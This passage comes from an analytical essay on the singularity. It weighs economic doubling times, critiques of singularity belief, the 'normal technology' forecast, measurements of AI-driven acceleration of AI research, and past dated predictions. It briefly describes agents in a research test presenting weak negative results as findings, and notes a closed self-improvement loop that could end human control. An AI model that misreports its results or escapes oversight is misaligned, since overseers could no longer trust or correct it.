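Some technology leaders say the singularity has begun, while Kurzweil still puts it in 2045, and no agreed measurement could show which of them is right. Eden and his colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to assess the debate. By 2009 they had found many valid criticisms but couldn't tell which claims the critics were attacking. Accounts of the singularity differed on its causes and dates, and on whether it was an event or a period.

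Eden concluded that "pulp" singularities are not scientific hypotheses. He meant the plots of films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, in which hostile machines hunt people or farm them for electricity. He complained that critics often attack these plots instead of the published arguments. He defended the careful versions of the singularity as hypotheses, so a sceptic can't cite him against the singularity in general.

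But his own definition requires superintelligence, and he found no practical scale for measuring minds unlike ours. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that scores an agent on how well it does across all computable environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. An environment's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, and no general procedure can compute that length.

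A better answer to the sceptics is to measure instead how long the world economy takes to double, as the economist Robin Hanson did in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008). He estimated that it doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. A third change of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

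By Hanson's measure, which is how quickly world output doubles, a singularity would be impossible to miss, and it hasn't begun. Output now grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Two past transitions are a very small sample, and estimates of prehistoric output are mostly guesses about population. The measure also leaves out the strangeness that Vinge cared about, since an economy could double every month and still be fairly predictable. But it does show that a claim about the singularity can be testable. Other forecasters have instead published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compares the scenario's first year with what happened.

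### The resemblance to religion

In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray places Kurzweil among people who have asked science to deliver what religion promised. Victorian researchers held séances to look for evidence of life after death. When Lenin died, a Soviet commission preserved his body. One of its members, the engineer Leonid Krasin, believed scientists would eventually raise the dead. Gray sees the hope of escaping death by merging with machines as a continuation of this tradition.

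Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, develops the comparison in more detail under the name "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace its structure to Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. Those texts divide the world into good and evil, and believers who feel out of place in it wait for a perfect world where they will live in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide the world into mind and body. Disappointed that brains learn slowly and die, they expect people to upload their minds into machines and join a computing civilisation that spreads across the universe. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction, and in Apocalyptic AI, technology produces an earthly paradise before machines displace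 biological life.

The parallel is close, but it fits these two writers much better than it fits the prediction as a whole. Good's argument doesn't involve uploading or any escape from death, and he came to suspect that the outcome would be extinction. A resemblance also can't show that a forecast is false. Nuclear war closely matches the popular idea of an apocalypse, but the missiles that could cause it exist. Still, if people have found this kind of story attractive for two thousand years, widespread belief in the latest version is weak evidence that it is true.

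The symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of the Panacea Society, which held to a prophecy that no evidence could disprove. Its members believed that a sealed box of writings by the prophet Joanna Southcott held the secrets of eternal peace, and they campaigned for England's bishops to come and open it. The bishops ignored them, so the belief was never tested. The last member died in 2012, still waiting. AI researchers' claims are easier to check because outsiders can test many of their systems.

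*The Singularity Prophets*, a 2020 essay in Current Affairs, makes a better argument because it concerns how believers handle evidence. It compares their reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a slight chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The essay says that "what begins in rationalism ends in faith", because if even a minute chance of human extinction outweighs every other concern, it no longer matters whether anyone has good evidence that the chance is real.

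The comparison to Pascal's wager is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from a minute probability. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks the probability is 20%, since that person can be asked to justify the number. Most of the range that Nielsen considered reasonable is far too high for the criticism to apply.

### Who gains from the prediction

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, has argued for more than two decades that talk of autonomous machines hides the people responsible for them. The title of an interview, *StarTalk: There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)* (Pangambam, 2026), sums up his position. He sees a language model as a way of combining what many people have written, and thinks that calling it a mind lets its owners avoid both crediting those people and answering for the results. If he is right, someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle is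 deferring to thousands of strangers without knowing who they are.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, applies a similar argument to forecasts, which he calls "politics masked as predictions". Executives who warn that superintelligence is coming present themselves as the only people able to manage it, and the warning helps justify enormous investment and light regulation. He notes that predictions of human-level AI have usually put it five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to attract money but distant enough to delay accountability. He argues that governments pay too little attention to existing harms, such as software that sets warehouse workers' pace and helps fire those who fall behind.

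The financial interest is large. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and that the report appeared shortly before a stock-market listing meant to value the company at $1.4 trillion. The evaluation organisation METR wrote the report, but Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

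Similar questions arose in May 2026, when Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work was new.

None of this makes the predictions false, and people with much less to gain have made similar ones. *The Singularity Prophets* cited Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and a pioneer of deep learning, as someone who considered superintelligence a minimal concern. He changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo,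 who later led the work on *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Financial interest doesn't settle opinion among critics of the predictions either, since Lanier works for Microsoft, which has invested some $13 billion in OpenAI.

These witnesses counter the charge of greed, but they shouldn't count as fully independent, because they trained in the same field as the executives and may share its errors. A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give its claims less weight and to ask for its logs.

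The complaint that predictors present choices as fate is harder to answer. O'Sullivan argues that the prophecy draws money and researchers into building ever larger models and away from other approaches, so that the future "narrows to match the prediction". This would make the prophecy a performative prediction, which can still be true, so his argument is more about responsibility than accuracy. If superintelligence arrives because investors paid for it, the forecasters will have been right that it would arrive but wrong to call it inevitable. Investors also can't guarantee that the research will work, however much they spend.

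O'Sullivan is less careful about history. He repeats the common mistake of crediting von Neumann with the idea of self-improving machines, even though he complains that such speculations gained authority through repetition.

### Imagination as evidence

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that there wasn't the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He said that being able to picture a future doesn't show that it is likely or even possible, and gave as examples the domed cities, nuclear-powered cars and jet-pack commuters that futurists imagined when he was a child. He added that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

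Pinker's point about imagination still holds, but his remark about processing power looks much weaker now. Machines hold conversations, prove theorems and write software, largely because researchers trained them with vastly more computing power. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. In 2008, someone who expected machines to do such things had to rely on extrapolation and analogy. Given these results, "not the slightest reason" is no longer a defensible summary, but they are evidence mainly for the early steps of the argument. Pinker could still ask what reason there is, beyond imagination, to think that each generation of machines will improve the next without slowing down.

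Imagination can also be more useful than he allowed. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that continued existing trends year by year and filled in the details with guesses. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) found the predictions "frighteningly accurate". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) agree about the technology but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One success doesn't prove much, since people remember the scenarios that came true and forget the others. Still, a story that starts from measured trends is better evidence than a picture of a domed city.

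Pinker's example of jet packs suggests that a prediction can also fail when the technology is possible but impractical. A test pilot flew a rocket belt in 1961, but it carried only enough fuel for about twenty seconds, which made it useless for getting to work.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a rival forecast on the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expects AI to be just as transformative, but it rejects the idea of AI as a separate species that determines its own future.

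Their mechanism has several stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan gives an example for each in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals make simple apps |
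| Adaptation | People and organisations change how they do things | Extreme personalisation |

A faster first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the others. A model may score very well on a test and still make too many mistakes for a company to sell the product built on it. Once a good product exists, employers have to reorganise work around it and regulators may have to approve it. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners at first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors. In a more recent case, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but the Mayo Clinic has since increased its radiology staff by 55%, according to the magazine Prospect.

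Narayanan and Kapoor predict from this that the large economic effects will take decades, that people and organisations will stay in control, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. They don't try to predict what comes after, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have predicted computers. Their forecast therefore has a horizon too, but it comes from the ordinary difficulty of foreseeing inventions rather than from a superior mind.

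The evidence on how fast AI is spreading depends on what one counts. The essay cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points if an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations had adopted it. Both can be right, because a company counts as an adopter when a few employees use a chatbot, long before it has changed how it works.

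AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a subtler objection, that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the change will take decades but wrong to treat earlier technologies as precedents for it.

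### What they conceded in 2026

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 essay had rejected a fast takeoff more flatly.

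By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they treat the obstacles as something people can alter. If AI finds drugs faster than hospitals can test them, for instance, the next question is how to speed up testing. This is sensible policy, and it makes the forecast of decades less firm, because successful reforms would shorten the delay.

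Their case for calm about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers, and on how much governments invest in resilience. They say it never depended on the speed of adoption, since an attacker can use a new capability at once, without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator.

Narayanan has also made a testable prediction. He expects that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden break, because people will still do the work between those tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its successor without people, which could end human control, and he would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power.

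The exception exposes him to the objection about thresholds. If the economy changed abruptly, he could say that this was a discontinuity, which the framework had never covered. To avoid this, he would have to say in advance how fast a change must be to count against him. A collapse in employment within two or three years of full task automation, with people still directing the research, would be a reasonable test.

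Slow diffusion also constrains some parts of the singularity prediction more than others. An AI laboratory can use its own models the day it finishes training them, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories delays the effects of the loop that Good described on everyone else, but not the loop itself. The oracle prediction is even less constrained for individuals, because a patient can ask a chatbot about a symptom without waiting the years a hospital needs to reorganise its work around a diagnostic system.

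## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

An AI laboratory can use its latest model to build the next one even if adoption elsewhere is slow, but each improvement may be harder to make than the one before. Whether Good's loop speeds up or slows down depends on the doubling ratio, which is the time each doubling of capability takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Progress accelerates while this ratio is below 1, slows while it is above 1, and is exponential while it is exactly 1.

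Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Ratio | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 39 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 | 26 years | Infinite |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the times form a geometric series that adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40 months. No laboratory could keep this up, because the twentieth doubling would have to take about ten hours, and training a large model takes weeks or months. But the first five doublings would make the machines 32 times as capable in less than three years, so a low ratio could change a great deal before it had to rise.

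At a doubling ratio of 1.2, the tenth doubling takes more than five years. Even with a ratio above 1, capability eventually passes every level. In Ord's equation, where r measures how strongly the level of technology affects the speed of improvement, the doubling ratio is 2¹⁻ʳ. A ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 1.5, and a ratio of 1.2 to an r of about 0.74.

### What moves the ratio

Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research F times as fast, while the next doubling takes H times as much research. Each doubling then takes H/F times as long as the one before. If F is 2, this ratio is 0.7 when H is 1.4 and 1.2 when H is 2.4. Doublings come faster in the first case even though problems get harder in both. An explosion therefore requires the researchers to improve faster than the problems get harder.

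Scarce computing power and slow experiments reduce F. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however quickly they think. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. If thinking and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, researchers who think twice as fast produce only √2, or about 1.4, times as much. With an H of 1.4, the ratio rises from 0.7 to about 1, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth.

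Companies have so far avoided this problem by buying more chips. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and it is quadrupling each year. Three more years of such growth would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year, roughly 8% of current US GDP. The growth will probably slow before then, and faster research would have to make up the difference.

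### Arguments that progress will slow

Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support, and he gives reasons to expect self-improvement to slow instead. Good ideas become harder to find, a process can go only as fast as its slowest part, and energy and materials run short. He considers the claim that self-improvement would keep accelerating extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders have to supply the evidence.

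For the first reason he cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That increase built up over about twenty doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last, and H was about 1.15. If each doubling had made the researchers even 20% faster, the ratio would have been below 1, and they would have outpaced the growing difficulty. Nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at a similar rate.

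Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in ability, for example in chess. Whether the gains look steady depends on the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a steadily rising rating means exponentially growing odds. An estimate of a doubling ratio therefore has to specify which quantity is doubling.

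Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raises several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). One is diminishing returns, which Chalmers also considered. If each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, their intelligence never gets beyond twice its starting level. This is more pessimistic than a ratio of 1.2, because the machines never complete a second doubling. Another objection is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's ability to do it. A program can become much better at translating Chinese without getting any better at designing translation programs, and that progress adds nothing to F.

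Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have limits, as speed does in physics, and he notes that no computer can solve certain problems, however fast it is. These limits in principle guarantee that the ratio will eventually rise for some kinds of ability, but they don't determine when. Chess programs are bound by the speed of light and still play far better than any person. Thorstad's point about energy and materials is partly about a limit in principle, since the supply is finite, but in practice it applies much earlier, when a laboratory can't get enough chips or electricity. Thorstad's arguments about ideas and bottlenecks, and Walsh's about diminishing returns, concern rates, so measurements can support or undermine them.

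Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that science meets a "complexity brake", because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system more deeply. They expected this to slow the study of human cognition, and so to delay any software that depended on it. Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, that the brain is simpler than it looks. He estimated that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which describe the brain, and he attributed the brain's intricacy to the same patterns being repeated an enormous number of times.

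The genome figure limits the length of the brain's recipe, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people studied the game for more than two thousand years and still missed much that a computer later found. Kurzweil had a better reply to Allen and Greaves's doubt that software could improve as fast as hardware. He cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. But a single figure for fifteen years can't show whether the later doublings came faster than the earlier ones.

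Language models did not need a theory of the brain, but the complexity brake could still apply to them if improving each new generation takes more specialised knowledge.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most direct public evidence on rates comes from METR's report on Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited them. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

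METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

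Part of the evidence for acceleration comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no other change of pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still reach that conclusion. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

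A faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

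Epoch AI found an earlier speedup in April 2024, when the best score on its index, across all developers, began to rise almost twice as fast. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. People invented both methods when AI did little of the research, so a good new idea can nearly double the pace of progress without AI speeding up its own improvement.

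### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories regularly report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they allocate computing power. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude led none of its model research and development in February and 26% in August. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved collaboration, in which Claude does large chunks under close direction. The two categories must overlap, since they total more than 100%.

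Claude's share of the work rose quickly, from nothing to a quarter in six months, but this alone would speed up research only modestly. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. Even if Claude did 90% instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the speedup to a factor of ten. Most of any larger speedup has to come from the work people and Claude do together, or from automating the last few tasks.

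Engineers' code output has grown more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had, on average, from 2021 to 2025. If coding and all other research work have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code multiplies research output by only √8, or about 2.8, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

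Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who didn't work on the assessment, has estimated what a doubled pace implies about the researchers. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to use it better. If only the second source speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. If each source originally contributed half, for example, it has to triple. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
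2. Researchers need experiments as well as thought. If both matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, research labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests about 10 times for today.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. The tenfold figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at about 12 times. The match is weaker support than it appears, because her answer depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. With a factor of 2.5 from the first step, labour has to speed up about 4 times if thought counts for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, but about 16 times if the shares are reversed.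 People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still overestimate how much they help.

### The parts that resist automation

If the last few tasks limit the speed of the whole, test results on those tasks matter more than the average. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two research papers that were not yet public, they gave an AI agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for chips and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering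 without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The logs show that the agents chose directions much like those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half their budget for using the model unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study, and across dozens of revisions their own reviews never recommended acceptance. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

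Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same question their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had also argued publicly that AI will behave like a normal technology. But the papers' faults were clear, and two other tests support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met its standard for employees on tasks from its own work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Fable 5 judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better, for 92 pairs. It agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

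Models newer than Opus 4.8 may do better at whole projects, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. If the weakness persists, AI will speed up the engineering much more than it speeds up deciding what to try and when to start again. Progress using known methods could still be rapid, but a person might have to come up with the next idea as important as reasoning models.

### From a speedup to a ratio

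Researchers used economic models in 2025 to try to estimate the ratio, which could not yet be observed. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought consider a future in which AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed. They estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Their central guess is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, 1.2 means a doubling ratio of about 0.89. If the first doubling took 12 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. But the range corresponds to ratios from 0.61, which would mean a very fast explosion, to 2.8, at which progress would stall almost at once.

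Much of the uncertainty about whether AI would speed up its own improvement concerns the computing power needed for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, research labour could replace computing power, so a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion. When they assumed that frontier experiments have to grow with the size of the best models, they got the opposite result, and extra labour was of little use without extra chips. Both versions used the same data, from a period when people did the research.

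METR's figure describes a change that has already happened, but it doesn't give the ratio between successive doubling times either. If one doubling is the gain that used to take 12 months, it takes 6.3 months at 1.9 times the old speed. If Anthropic moved to a faster but constant pace in October 2025, the ratio was about 0.53 for one doubling and has been 1 since. If the pace kept rising during the year, the ratio may still be below 1. If it stayed at 0.53, the next doubling would take 3.3 months, and all later ones would fit into the four months after that. Cotra has this continued acceleration in mind when she warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published average is consistent with either pattern.

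The earlier acceleration looked more like a one-time increase in the rate of progress. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of progress since 2023 and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. On those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A straight line on these measures means a constant doubling time, so the ratio dropped below 1 when reasoning models arrived and then returned to about 1.

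Even a constant pace of progress would now be some evidence of feedback. Cotra argues that if ideas keep getting harder to find and Anthropic hires no faster than before, AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at the new speed. That growth would be enough for a ratio of 1, but an explosion would require the contribution to grow even faster.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company would cross when AI makes its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold is clear enough to check, but it concerns speed, so a company could cross it and then continue at a steady doubled pace for years.

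Growing budgets also complicate any estimate. Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled each year during its recent progress, so the ratio observed there includes the effect of the added chips. Good's argument depends on the ratio that better machine researchers would produce without more chips. A laboratory could measure this by giving successive models the same chips and asking each to improve the best system then available, so that later models faced the harder problems their predecessors had left. The scores in METR's report show only the net effect of better researchers, harder problems and more chips.

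## How dated predictions have fared

Most of the people who made the singularity famous gave dates, and some of those dates have passed. The table lists their predictions with two others about machine intelligence, by Alan Turing and Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research.

| Author | Made in | Prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | After five minutes of questions, an average judge will have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person | About 2000 | Missed, but true by 2025 |
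| Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer will match the human brain's computing power | 2010 | True by his estimate of the brain, but without human-level AI |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence would be a surprise before 2005 or after 2030 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
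| Moravec | 1999 | A freely moving robot will have a person's intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity will occur | 2045 | Open |

Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. By that standard, Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has already come true. But he also has a $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor (IEEE Spectrum, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, 2010), and its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate.

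Moravec's predicted date for the hardware was about right. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2005, but nobody knew how to program it to hold a conversation.

A prediction that something will happen "by 2029" is wrong only if the event happens later or never. If it happens in 2010, the prediction still counts as correct, even though the forecaster expected much slower progress. A list of deadlines therefore tends to make forecasters look too hasty, even in a field where many others underestimated the pace of progress. Vinge's is the only prediction in the table with an earliest date as well as a latest one.

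### Ninety-five predictions

Famous predictions are also a poor sample, because people remember the bold ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability.

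Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. When a forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many predictions still clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 13 of the other 33 falling in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

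Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison between experts and laypeople was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala both accept this. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, and the data did not record who was an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a layperson, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

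Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who made them. One group consists of people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
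| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because of what they know, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon. The table can't show which group was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

The cluster remains after the correction, except among the "others". A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it makes the subject important now and is unlikely to be proved wrong before they retire. A convenient date can still be right, though. Someone who said in 2012 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2027 to 2037, which no longer looks rash.

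### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly suggested in 2007 that people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window, so predictions cluster there only slightly, if at all.

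The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner, because they have less time left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. Neither test supports the law, though they are not independent because both use the same collection of predictions. They also don't rule out a looser tendency to predict AI within one's own lifetime, which for a 30-year-old could mean almost any time this century.

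### Why expertise helps so little

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons apart from the data to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts do well at tasks that repeat, that can be broken into parts, and above all that quickly show them whether they were right. A weather forecaster can check a prediction the next day and make another, but someone who predicts AI in 25 years may retire before finding out, and gets no practice in the meantime. Of the conditions for good expert judgment that Armstrong and Sotala listed, predicting the date of human-level AI clearly met only one, that everybody expects some errors.

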